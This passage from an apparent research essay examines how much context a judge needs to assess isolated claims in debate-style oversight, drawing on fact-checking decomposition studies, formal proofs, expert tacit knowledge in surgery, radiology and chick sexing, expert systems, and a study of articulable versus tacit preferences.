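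Fodor relied on a loose analogy with science. Scientists may take decades over a hypothesis and draw on each other's fields, whereas a person who decides in a minute consults a tiny part of what she knows and is often right. Even if anything a person knows may bear on a claim, it doesn't follow that much of it does. Holism, as philosophers call this family of views, is a good reason not to promise that a claim is safe to judge alone, but it provides no estimate of how often isolated judgement goes wrong.

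### When the evidence is enough

The condition for safe isolation is easy to state in terms of probability. Let S be the claim, q the evidence that comes with it, and c any further context that a competent person would bring. The evidence suffices if

P(S | q, c) = P(S | q)

In words, someone who has seen q would not change her mind about S after learning c. The claim about a software library's version nearly meets this condition. Once a judge has seen the version number in a file on the live system, the program's history and its authors' habits make no difference.

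For a judge who answers only "true" or "false", the condition is stricter than necessary. If further context would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, she gives the same verdict either way. In prover-estimator debate, which works with probabilities, such small shifts can matter.

A judge who lacks context is also not necessarily biased. If her probabilities are right for the evidence she has, they already average over the contexts that she cannot see:

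Σ P(c | q) × P(S | q, c) = P(S | q), summed over every possible c

Four in five of the claims that the judge rates at 0.80 will be true, however little she has read. She will be wrong about particular claims that a better-informed person would get right, but not systematically in one direction. This no longer holds when somebody has picked the evidence for its effect. If a debater searches forty log entries for the one that suits him, the judge will overrate that entry unless she allows for the search. Ought's participants met a misleading quotation of this sort. In a debate, an interested party nearly always chooses the evidence for leaf claims.

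### Ten small facts

In an invented example, a judge has to rule on the claim "Tuesday's release caused Tuesday's outage", where a release is a new version of a company's software. Before seeing any evidence, she thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, so her odds are 1 to 1. The claim comes with a line from the error log showing that the trouble began eleven minutes after the release. She thinks such a line is four times as likely if the release was to blame than if it wasn't. Her odds rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and she rules that the claim is true.

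The company's engineers know ten other things. The release was a small one, and it had passed its tests. Tuesday is the busiest day of the week. A supplier had complained of a slow network that morning. An outage in March looked similar and followed no release at all. The other five are equally undramatic. Suppose that each fact has a 37 per cent chance of being true if the release was to blame and a 50 per cent chance if it was not. Each then multiplies the odds by 0.37/0.50, or 0.74. Suppose also that the facts are independent, in the sense that once someone knows whether the release was to blame, learning one of them tells her nothing about the others. After *k* facts the odds are 4 × 0.74ᵏ:

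| Background facts known | Odds that the release was to blame | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 2.96 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.19 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1.20 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.89 to 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.20 to 1 | 0.16 |

Each of the ten facts hardly matters alone, so an editor who asked of each one whether it would change the verdict would leave them all out of the claim. But any five together reverse the verdict, and all ten make the claim about as unlikely as it had seemed likely without them.

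None of the knowledge here is tacit. The ten facts are ordinary sentences that fit on half a page, and an outsider who read them could also arrive at 0.16. An engineer who says the outage "didn't feel like the release" may be adding up facts like these without listing them. Her knowledge would then be a large amount of context that could be written down, though from outside it would be hard to distinguish from an intuition she could never explain.

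Listing the facts gives the outsider the engineers' information but not their sense of how much each fact should change the odds. Suppose she reads all ten facts but thinks that each one multiplies the odds by only 0.9. She ends at odds of about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 0.58, and still judges the claim true. She may also miss that several facts are signs of the same thing, such as a busy day, and count it several times.

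### Writing the context back in

Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that it stands alone. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki et al., 2021) defines it for single sentences, requiring that the rewritten sentence be interpretable with no text around it and true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in context. In the paper's example, a Wikipedia article on Croatia at the football World Cup says that "their best result thus far" was reaching the final in 2018. An annotator replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup" after "thus far".

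Annotators left 31 per cent of the sentences in the 11,290 training examples as they were, edited 60 per cent, and marked 9 per cent as infeasible. Infeasible sentences often belong to a story or depend heavily on the sentences before them. For instance, the statement "the metals' ratios are even greater", from a passage on thermodynamic temperature, can't be understood without the preceding comparison between melting ice and warming water.

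These figures come from relatively easy material. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia after a pilot study showed that news and literary writing were much harder, and they selected sentences so that about 90 per cent could be made to stand alone with simple edits. Even within Wikipedia, annotators found medical and mathematical articles harder because they require considerable background knowledge, and the final dataset covers topics that need little. Choi and colleagues also left out what a sentence implies but does not state. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and hears that its best result was reaching the final, the answer implies "no", but the rewritten sentence need not preserve this. They also did not try to spell out the time, place and culture in which the sentence was written.

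Their test requires only that a reader can understand a sentence, not that the reader can tell whether it is true. The claim about the empty list would pass if it named the program and the function. A stranger would then know exactly what it meant but still not know that the nightly report existed.

In *Molecular Facts* (2024), Anisha Gunjal and Greg Durrett added a second requirement, that the rewriting should add as little as possible. A claim with too much added context is harder to check, and if it is false, it isn't immediately clear which part is wrong. Their method focuses on names that several people share. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) object that the method makes the language model resolve every such ambiguity and lets it draw on its own memory rather than the source text.

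Metropolitansky and Larson also doubt that people can tell by reading a claim whether it has enough context. Their example "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but it comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with Smith's support for regulation. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulating health care or AI and mark the claim false, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence. A claim can also look incomplete when it isn't. One example says that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount, and only one court fits that description.

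They therefore propose to test how missing context affects the verdict on a claim. A language model writes a second version of each claim that includes all the context the source offers. A fact-checking program then searches for evidence on each version separately and gives each a verdict. Missing context counts as harmful only if the two verdicts differ. This is close to a practical test of the isolation condition, and because it adds all the context at once, it can detect small facts that change the verdict only in combination.

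Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to 49,791 claims that four programs had extracted from a chatbot's answers, using two search engines. Only 10 to 16 per cent of the claims, depending on the program, contained all the available context. Most of the missing context made no difference, but in 11.5 to 13.5 per cent of cases the short claim and the full claim received different verdicts. In a further 7 to 10 per cent, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. They illustrate this with the claim that a man called Miller "has been described as an architect". The source meant the architect of an immigration policy, but a search might turn up somebody who designs buildings. Their own program, Claimify, did best, with acceptable results for about 81 per cent of its claims, compared with 78 or 79 per cent for the others.

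When people read the claims themselves, they find far fewer problems. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found 13, or 3.2 per cent, that needed the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, examined how a program had split 120 passages. Eleven had problems, including five in which the meaning had shifted slightly and two with a reference that the program had not resolved. Correcting the faulty splits made little difference to the scores.

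An auditor who looks for unresolved pronouns would pass the claim about John Smith, which may explain part of the gap between 3 per cent and one in eight. Another part is probably noise, because each version of a claim had its own search, chance differences in the results could change a verdict, and a language model made every judgement. The test could also miss some losses, because the fuller versions drew only on the question and the five preceding sentences. If a decisive fact was elsewhere, neither version contained it.

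Some sentences cannot be rewritten to stand alone because the source does not settle what they mean. Claimify sets a sentence aside if readers of the original text would probably disagree about how to interpret it. One example mentions "the announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi", which leaves open whether Taniguchi made the announcement or designed the project. Another contains a prediction for "as early as 10 years from now", but the text gives no date. Such sentences were uncommon. Metropolitansky and Larson dropped 9 per cent of all sentences from a later comparison for being ambiguous in this way or malformed, and 8 per cent of all sentences were malformed. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, likewise allow their program to mark a sentence as one it cannot make stand alone.

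Rewriting can also replace a false claim with a true one. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes an answer that gives a false detail about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the program that splits the answer into claims writes his correct date of birth instead, a judge will rightly approve a claim that the answer did not make.

### Do smaller claims improve checking?

Fact-checkers split claims in the hope that smaller pieces are easier to check, but the evidence for this is mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting each claim into two to four smaller facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on specialised checking programs, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that checking programs do not perform best on the smallest claims.

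Magomere and colleagues compared several ways of splitting texts on the same six tests, using a score out of 100 that weights true and false claims equally. A method that averaged 23 pieces per text scored 65.5, their own method averaged 8 and scored 71.8, and a third averaged fewer than 2 and scored 65.9. The methods differ in more than the number of pieces (another with about 8 scored 69.8), so the comparison does not prove that 8 is the right number, but it does show that splitting too much and splitting too little both carry risks. On one set of long answers, the third method recognised only 8 per cent of those containing unsupported statements, because a mostly correct answer looks correct as a whole. Magomere and colleagues' method recognised half of them.

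How a program splits a claim matters at least as much as how finely it splits it. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) tested a rigid scheme that asks who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each question separately. In the worst case, with a small language model checking short claims about Wikipedia topics, accuracy fell from 88.7 to 61.1 per cent. Checking the retrieved evidence again against the full claim raised it to 78.7. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which the rigid scheme lowered accuracy, this extra step recovered about half of the loss. A more flexible split into single facts did far less harm. It was more accurate than checking the whole claim in four of eight comparisons and less accurate in the other four, with differences ranging from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 4.6.

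Dey and Collomosse also describe an error that arises only when someone puts the pieces of a claim back together. Each document supports one part of the claim, but the documents do not describe the same event. Suppose the claim is that the minister visited the flooded town in May. One article might place her in the town in March, another report the flood, and a third report that she travelled in May. Each piece then has evidence, but the claim is still false, and a judge who approves the pieces one at a time would not notice the error.

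Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They split 399 complicated Twitter rumours about five news events into 1,169 smaller claims. Three doctoral students then read the related news articles, judged each small claim, and marked the sentences that settled it. Splitting improved a language model's verdicts on the rumours only when each small claim came with its own marked sentences. When the model received all the articles again after every small claim, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse. Wrong verdicts on the small claims also caused errors in the verdicts on whole rumours, and the checker did less damage by abstaining than by guessing.

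Tran, Mai and Le (2026) are more optimistic. In *CREDENCE*, they cite two 2023 studies as showing that systems verify compound sentences much more accurately when they split them first. Their own program splits sentences and then repairs the pieces, for example by changing "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" to "Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921". Such mixed results fit Akhter and colleagues' view that the benefit of splitting depends on conditions.

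All of these checkers are language models, many of them small, so the results are weak evidence about human judges. But the results do undermine the assumption that shorter claims are easier to judge. In Akhter and colleagues' study, splitting claims helped after people who had read whole articles chose the right sentences for each piece, so someone still needed to know the whole article to decide what the judge of each piece should see.

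### Short strings and formal proofs

The length of a claim does not show how much context it needs. Nobody can say whether "y = a · b" is true without knowing what the three letters stand for, and the definitions may be pages away. Claims that appear late in a debate tend to need more context, because they build on terms that the debaters introduced earlier.

The formal version of the factored cognition hypothesis leaves this problem out. Its measure of difficulty, d(s), applies to statements, and a statement in that model is what the words mean once every term has its intended sense, not the words themselves. The model also assumes that the honest debater always uses terms consistently, which sets ambiguity aside. So the hypothesis can hold, with every leaf easy for the judge as measured by d(s), even when a leaf can't be judged from its text alone. The debaters or the designers of the protocol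 still have to get from the text to its intended meaning.

Mathematicians can make a claim's context explicit by writing its proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every symbol in the proof has a definition that a computer can look up, and every step names the earlier results it uses. A step may depend on thousands of definitions, but all of them are explicit, so a program can check the step without tacit knowledge of the subject.

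Formal proofs also meet the isolation condition, for a reason that ordinary evidence cannot match. If a conclusion follows from certain premises, it still follows when someone adds more:

if Γ ⊢ S, then Γ, c ⊢ S

Here Γ is the list of premises, c is any further statement, and the sign ⊢ means "suffices to prove". No later discovery can weaken the step from Γ to S. The log entry about the outage is different, because ten ordinary facts reversed its effect.

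A proof does not, however, show whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, and requires only that its output always be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement. The programmer should also have required that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone who knows what sorting is for can see the omission, but the proof checker cannot detect it.

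Conventions can create the same gap. Lean's main mathematical library defines division by zero as zero so that every division has a value. Someone could therefore use it to prove that the average of a list of response times is never negative, even when the list is empty. The theorem would be correct, but the real function would still crash on an empty list. To notice this, a reader has to know both the library's convention and how the program behaves.

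A proof's premises can also be wrong. A proof that no caller passes an empty list starts from a formal description of the program. If the description omits the nightly report, which does pass one, the proof is valid but its conclusion is false of the live system. Even with a proof, then, a person has to compare the description with the live system, and no proof can do that for her because the live system is not a formal text.

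### Reference, defeaters and skill

A reader judging an isolated claim may lack three kinds of context: what its words refer to, facts that would cancel its support, and the skill to weigh the evidence. Adding text to the claim supplies some of these better than others.

Reference is the easiest kind of context to supply. It covers pronouns, names, dates, definitions, the scope of a word such as "never", and qualifications like the podcast about electric vehicles. Someone who has the source can usually add these in a few words, and programs now do so fairly reliably. The exceptions are sentences whose meaning the source leaves open, which only the author could clarify, and phrases that look complete but are not. An outcome test like Metropolitansky and Larson's can expose some of these phrases.

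Defeaters are facts that cancel the support a piece of evidence seems to give. Philosophers distinguish facts that count directly against the claim from facts that only break the link between the evidence and the claim. If the automated tests show no empty lists, the fact that an empty list arrived last night is a defeater of the first kind. The fact that the tests never run the nightly report is of the second kind, because it leaves the claim open but makes the tests worthless as evidence about that caller. Dey and Collomosse label evidence that fails in this second way "undercutter" and say that their method does not repair it, because the decisive information may not be in the cited text.

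A sentence is enough to state most defeaters, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. An author can add the nightly report, the new customer and the filter to the claim about the empty list, but the judge still has to accept that nothing else matters. That is a claim about the whole program, with the same weakness as "these are all the callers". Adding more context lengthens the claim and makes an omission less likely, but can't rule one out. An opponent with a reason to look for defeaters may be better at finding them than an author who has no such reason.

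Skill includes judging how much weight a fact deserves, seeing a shape in an X-ray, and recognising that three pieces of evidence are one. The outsider who weighed each of the ten facts at 0.9 had read everything the engineers knew and still reached the wrong verdict. Sometimes a number can replace the skill. If the company has kept records, the author can state in the claim that 37 per cent of outages caused by a release, and 50 per cent of the others, happened on a busy day, and the outsider can then do the arithmetic. Without records, the author can only add his own estimate of the weight, which the outsider has to take on trust. Adding instructions for estimating it would lead to the regress of rules, since she would need skill to apply them too.

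## How much do experts leave out when they explain a judgement?

An author can write an expert's background into a claim only if the expert mentions it. The laser builders left out decisive facts without realising it, but Collins did not count how many. Other researchers have counted such omissions by comparing what experts say with a fuller record of what their work requires. These counts don't distinguish what experts couldn't state from what they just didn't mention, so it also matters what happened when somebody pressed them for more.

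### Steps missing from surgeons' lessons

Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interviews for finding out how experts work. Typically, the interviewer lets the expert describe a task freely, then goes through it again and asks at each step what she looks for, what else she could do and how she chooses. Supporters of the method believe that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts stop noticing much of what they do.

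Sullivan and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, studied the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three experts teaching it, then interviewed them. Interviews with three other surgeons helped the researchers draw up a reference list of 46 items: 14 points of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions. While teaching, the experts left out on average 10 of the 14 points, 14 of the 27 actions and 3.6 of the 5 decisions. They explained how to carry out an action, rather than just naming it, for only about one action in eight.

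In the interviews, the experts named on average 44 per cent of the list before any prompting and 66 per cent after it. Prompting therefore recovered about two fifths of what they had first left out, but they still omitted a third of the list.

These percentages come from only three surgeons and five decisions, and a teacher may skip a step because she thinks the class already knows it. But other work supports the result. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, a review about the care of newborns, estimates that experts usually leave out about 70 per cent of the decisions that a medical task requires. Richard Clark, one of Sullivan's co-authors, had found omissions on a similar scale among trauma surgeons.

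The reference list contains only things that some surgeon said, and this limitation matters more here than the sample size. If every surgeon relied on a clue that none could name, the clue would not be on the list, and nobody would count it as an omission. The study therefore measures only unwritten knowledge that at least one surgeon could state.

Asking several experts helps because they forget different things. If the maintainer forgets the nightly report, a colleague who once repaired it may remember. In a 1994 study of expert programmers, Chao and Salvendy found that one programmer supplied roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the knowledge needed for a task, depending on the kind of task. Six programmers together still supplied only roughly 60 to 90 per cent.

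The recovered material helps learners. The review of newborn care cites a pooled analysis in which instruction based on these interviews had an effect of 0.87 standard deviations, which would put the average learner ahead of about four in five of those taught in other ways. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* attributes more of the benefit to the extra detail than to how the designers arranged the lesson. Learning a procedure differs from judging a claim, but someone judging the claim "the surgeon should have stopped at this point" would also need to know the decisions that experts leave out.

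### Reasons that played no part

An interviewer who presses for reasons may also get wrong ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

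Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly lead someone to it, and that they mistake this for remembering how they reached it. If so, an outsider who knows only the outline of the situation should name the causes about as accurately as the person who made the judgement.

Nisbett and Bellows tested how well people can report what influenced their judgement, using a job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her and then said how far each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how each detail would influence them. The researchers correlated both sets of answers with the details' actual effects on the ratings (1 means perfect agreement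 and 0 means none). For ratings of her intelligence, the correlation was 0.94 for the readers and 0.98 for the outsiders. For ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did no better or worse.

Critics soon objected that some of the statistical tests in these studies were unsuitable, and a reanalysis of the job-application data found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves warned that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They asked their questions after the judgement, whereas other psychologists have defended reports people give while still working on a problem.

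The people in these experiments were not experts either. For evidence about professionals, Nisbett and Wilson relied on a 1971 review of studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave to each indicator. Researchers compared those figures with weights they had worked out statistically from the same people's judgements. The two sets differed seriously, but in almost every study they agreed to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement to training, because both professions learn explicit rules for weighing evidence and can recite them. They suggested testing this by asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If her answer predicts her own judgements as well as her description of her own weights does, that description only repeats the rules she learned.

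A checker can often ignore what actually led the expert to her judgement, because a stated reason that is true and supports the claim is good evidence even if she thought of it afterwards. A weak stated reason is harder to handle. Suppose the maintainer, asked why she distrusts one caller, says that it is old code. The checker knows that plenty of old code works and dismisses her worry. She may have distrusted the caller because it resembled another that once failed, but the checker never hears about that.

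### Half a second with a mammogram

Some experts give verdicts without reasons. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told WBUR (2016) that radiologists, like airport screeners and people who study satellite images, often say they just know an image is bad when it comes up. In 2013 he, Karla Evans and others tested this by showing mammograms to 55 radiologists. The radiologists beat chance after seeing an image for a quarter of a second, but people whose only training was a short tutorial did not.

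Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, followed this up with four experiments. Radiologists saw an image for half a second and rated how abnormal it looked. When the image showed a whole breast or a pair, they also marked on a blank outline where they thought the abnormality was. Evans and colleagues measured performance with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

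d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of abnormal images that the radiologist calls abnormal, and F is the share of normal images that she calls abnormal. The function z converts each share into a distance along a bell curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Someone with a d′ of 1 who makes both kinds of error equally often is right 69 per cent of the time.

In the second experiment, 15 radiologists looked at one breast at a time and reached a d′ of 1.16, or 72 per cent. Their marks on the outline were not significantly better than random ones. They also reached a d′ of 0.59, or about 62 per cent, on images of a breast with no visible cancer from women who had cancer in the other breast. In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) showed 23 radiologists earlier mammograms of women whose cancer doctors found only at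 a later screening. The radiologists picked up a signal in these mammograms before overt signs appeared.

An ordinary diagnosis of a mammogram divides easily into smaller claims. "This image is abnormal" might rest on "there is a mass here" and "its edge is irregular", and a second radiologist can look at the same place and agree or disagree. A radiologist who judges the image from a glimpse cannot name a place or a feature, so a checker has only the claim that the image is abnormal. Only others with the same training can check that claim at a glance.

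Evans and colleagues tried to find the missing sub-claim themselves. One candidate was that the two breasts look different, but radiologists still beat chance when the researchers paired breasts from different women, and when they showed only one breast. Another was that the tissue is dense, which is a known risk factor, but other radiologists' ratings of density had almost no correlation with the ratings of abnormality. Removing the coarse patterns from the images made no significant difference to performance, while removing the fine detail cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26. The signal therefore seems to be something in the fine texture of the tissue, which suggests where to look for a rule but doesn't give a novice a way to judge an image.

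Their last experiment showed small patches, each covering about an eighth of a breast. On patches without a tumour, from women who had cancer, d′ was only 0.33 to 0.40. Weak independent signals add up, however. If *n* patches each give a signal of strength d′, the best way of combining them gives

d′ (combined) = √n × d′ (single)

Eight independent patches would bring the total to between 0.9 and 1.1. The real total is probably lower, because neighbouring patches share some information and a whole breast without visible cancer gave only 0.59. Still, the patches add up much as the ten facts about the outage do, and a checker who sees only one patch has almost nothing to go on. But an engineer could write out the ten facts as sentences, while no radiologist can do this for the patches.

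### Can radiologists say where?

Other researchers dispute the claim that radiologists detect a tumour without any idea where it is. Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, tested twelve experts with an average of 22 years' experience. Half of the 160 images contained a single distinct mass. When the experts correctly reported a mass after seeing an image for a quarter of a second, they clicked exactly on it 35 per cent of the time in fatty breasts, where a mass is easy to see, and 11 per cent of the time in dense breasts, where it is hard to see. Random clicks would have succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time.

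Many of the misses were close to the mass, and others landed on harmless features that resembled one. Once Carrigan and colleagues allowed for near misses, there were few cases left in which a mass was detected but not located, and in dense breasts lucky guesses could explain those. A later study, *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, used chest X-rays shown for a fifth of a second. Nodules drew radiologists' attention to their location even when the nodules were irrelevant to the task, though the experiment did not establish whether the radiologists were aware of them.

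The images may explain much of the disagreement. Some of the abnormalities in the 2013 study were distortions of the tissue, which have no clear boundary to click on, whereas Carrigan and colleagues used only distinct masses. They accept that their objection has less force against the results for the opposite breast and for patches without a tumour, because those images contain nothing to locate. The best evidence for a verdict without parts therefore comes from images in which the signal is weakest:

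| What the radiologists saw | d′ | Accuracy if both errors are equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Patch without a tumour, from a woman with cancer, half a second | 0.33–0.40 | 57–58% |
| Mass in a dense breast, quarter of a second | 0.44 | 59% |
| Opposite breast, no visible cancer, half a second | 0.59 | 62% |
| Breast with an abnormality, half a second | 1.16 | 72% |
| Mass in a fatty breast, quarter of a second | 2.39 | 88% |
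| Ordinary reading without a time limit | 2.5–3.0 | 89–93% |

Nobody proposes to diagnose cancer at a glance, because most of the women flagged would be healthy. Evans and colleagues put the share of screened women who have breast cancer at about 0.3 per cent, or 30 in 10,000. A radiologist judging at a glance with a d′ of 1 would flag about 21 of those 30, along with some 3,080 healthy women. A flag therefore multiplies a woman's odds of cancer by about 2.2, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. A checker who cannot see what the radiologist sees can still use that number, but it justifies little more than a closer look at the image.

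### Sexing chicks from photographs

Philosophers often cite sexing day-old chicks as a skill that nobody can put into words. Male and female chicks look alike from the outside, so a professional opens the chick's vent and looks for a small bead of tissue, which comes in many shapes. After years of practice, the best can sort about a thousand chicks an hour with 98 per cent accuracy.

In 1987 the psychologists Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested whether the visual part of this skill was really so hard to explain. They consulted a man who had been sexing chicks for about fifty years, and used what they learned to write a short instruction on where to find the bead and how to judge its shape. A male's bead is rounded outwards, while a female's is flat or hollow. Novices judged 18 photographs, including rare and difficult types, with about 60 per cent accuracy before reading the instruction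 and 84 per cent afterwards. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and professionals scored about 72 per cent on the same photographs.

LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, a page for researchers on learning, describes this as a short activity that brought novices close to expert performance, which is true for judging photographs. Somebody else had already caught each chick, opened the vent without injuring it and taken a clear picture of the right spot. The novices also did not have to work at a rate of one chick every three or four seconds. The professionals scored far lower on the photographs than they do at work, probably because the photographs lacked clues that they get from a live chick. The instruction taught only one part of the skill, so a hatchery would still have to train its sexers.

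That part matters most for checking claims. The instruction replaced "this chick is male", which had seemed to be a verdict only an expert could give, with "the bead is rounded outwards", which a stranger can check against a photograph. People in the trade had called the skill an intuition for decades, but a page of text conveyed much of it once someone had worked out which feature to describe. Whether a similar page is possible for the glimpsed mammogram is unknown. The tutorial in the 2013 experiment did not test this, because the experimenters did not know which feature to teach.

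### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists tried to write down experts' judgement on a larger scale. They built expert systems, programs that reasoned with hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, advised doctors on blood infections. One of its rules was, in effect, that if the infection is in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence that they belong to the group *Bacteroides*. The rule had a weight of 0.7 on a scale up to 1, so the doctors who supplied the rules had to put a number on the strength of the evidence as well as state the facts.

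Getting these rules out of the experts was so slow that in 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, a leader of the Stanford work, called it the bottleneck of the field. Experts found it hard to list their rules on request, but they did better when shown a particular mistake. Randall Davis's program TEIRESIAS showed a doctor a case that MYCIN had got wrong and the chain of rules behind the answer. The doctor looked for the wrong or missing step and supplied a rule to repair it. A debate could help in a similar way, because an opponent's wrong argument may remind an expert of a fact that she would never have volunteered.

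With enough hours of this work, the rules became good. In a blind comparison published in 1979, specialists rated MYCIN's advice on ten meningitis cases as acceptable 65 per cent of the time, a higher share than for any of the Stanford doctors in the comparison. In such cases the limit was time and money. Keeping rules up to date was also expensive. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to assemble computer orders, grew from under a thousand rules to several thousand, and engineers had to revise a large share of them every year as the products changed.

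In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus drew a different conclusion from the bottleneck. They argued that beginners follow rules while experts recognise situations, so an expert asked for rules falls back on those he learned as a beginner. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of why clinicians and stockbrokers could partly describe their own weighting. It fits MYCIN less well, because a beginner's rules should not have matched specialists. However, builders of expert systems chose narrow problems that experts already discussed in words, and they had more reason to publish successes than failures, so their record tells us little about skills like reading X-rays.

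### The remainder

Most of what experts left out in these studies was unwritten but could be put into words. Another surgeon had mentioned every item missing from the surgeons' lessons. Chao and Salvendy's six programmers left out between a tenth and two fifths, and a seventh programmer might have supplied some of that. The clearest case of knowledge that nobody managed to put into words is the signal in the glimpsed mammograms, which neither the radiologists nor the scientists who studied them could describe. Detecting it is a perceptual skill, and a weak one when used alone. These results do not yield an overall percentage, because a list compiled from what experts say cannot include knowledge that none of them can put into words.

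To measure that remainder, researchers would need a different experiment, using cases whose answers they can learn independently, as when a chick grows up or a laboratory examines a tumour. They would give a novice everything that experts have been able to state and measure how far the novice still falls short of the experts. Biederman and Shiffrar did nearly this and found no remaining shortfall on their photographs. A software company could question the maintainer and her colleagues about twenty suspicious callers, write down everything they say, and give the notes to a competent stranger. After the callers have run for a year, it could compare the accuracy of the stranger's verdicts with hers. If she is still right more often, either the notes omit something she uses or the stranger lacks her practice in weighing what they contain.

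## How much of a shared judgement survives as written criteria?

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison much like the test of the maintainer's notes, but with AI models instead of people. One model scored texts against a long list of written criteria for, say, a good short story or research paper. Another learned directly from thousands of texts and people's verdicts on them. The articulability gap is the part of a shared human preference that the model trained on examples predicts and the model given written criteria does not.

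The study uses 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgements, and has 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: programming, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from existing records of which code changes maintainers accepted, which papers a conference took, which stories an editor picked and which jokes readers upvoted, and none were made for the study. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are vote and engagement totals.

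### Programs, criteria and examples

Each task had three predictors. The simplest, V (for "verifiable"), uses only programs, such as a check that a code change makes failing tests pass. VA adds "articulable" criteria, which a language model applies after reading the text. One criterion for mathematics asks for a "brief, inevitable, clear argument". VAT, the full model, is Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model with eight billion parameters, trained on the texts, their criterion scores and the verdicts. (The T stands for "tacit".) Spangher and colleagues also trained it without the criterion scores, and used whichever version predicted better. They then computed two differences:

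verifiability gap = score of VA − score of V

articulability gap = score of VAT − score of VA

Some of the criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models generated others from texts paired with the verdicts on them. The list could therefore include criteria that no expert had stated, as long as a language model could put them into words.

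### Upvotes on short stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. The predictors had to tell popular stories from less popular ones. Their score is the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen less popular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

Programs alone reached 0.609, programs with written criteria 0.665, and the full model 0.792. Because guessing already earns 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the criteria capture is

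(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 0.57

The criteria account for about 57 per cent of what the full model can predict, not 57 per cent of what readers like. If a better model reached 0.85, the share would fall to 47 per cent even if the criteria stayed the same. Spangher and colleagues found that their full models were still improving with more training data.

The criteria's share also depends on which clues count as legitimate. A trained model may pick up features that predict upvotes but have little to do with a story's quality. For the stories, the researchers listed 70 such features, including the density of blank lines and the number of dialogue marks. When they removed everything these features could predict from the full model's score, its AUC fell to 0.737. Against that figure, the criteria's share is 0.165 / 0.237, or about 70 per cent. The correction probably removes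 too much, because longer stories can also be better.

All 70 features have descriptions in words, so they are not examples of knowledge that cannot be stated. Adding them to the written criteria raised the AUC from about 0.67 to 0.69, which gives a share of about 65 per cent. For this task, between 57 and 70 per cent of the shared judgement survives as written criteria, depending on how one treats clues that people can state but would not offer as reasons.

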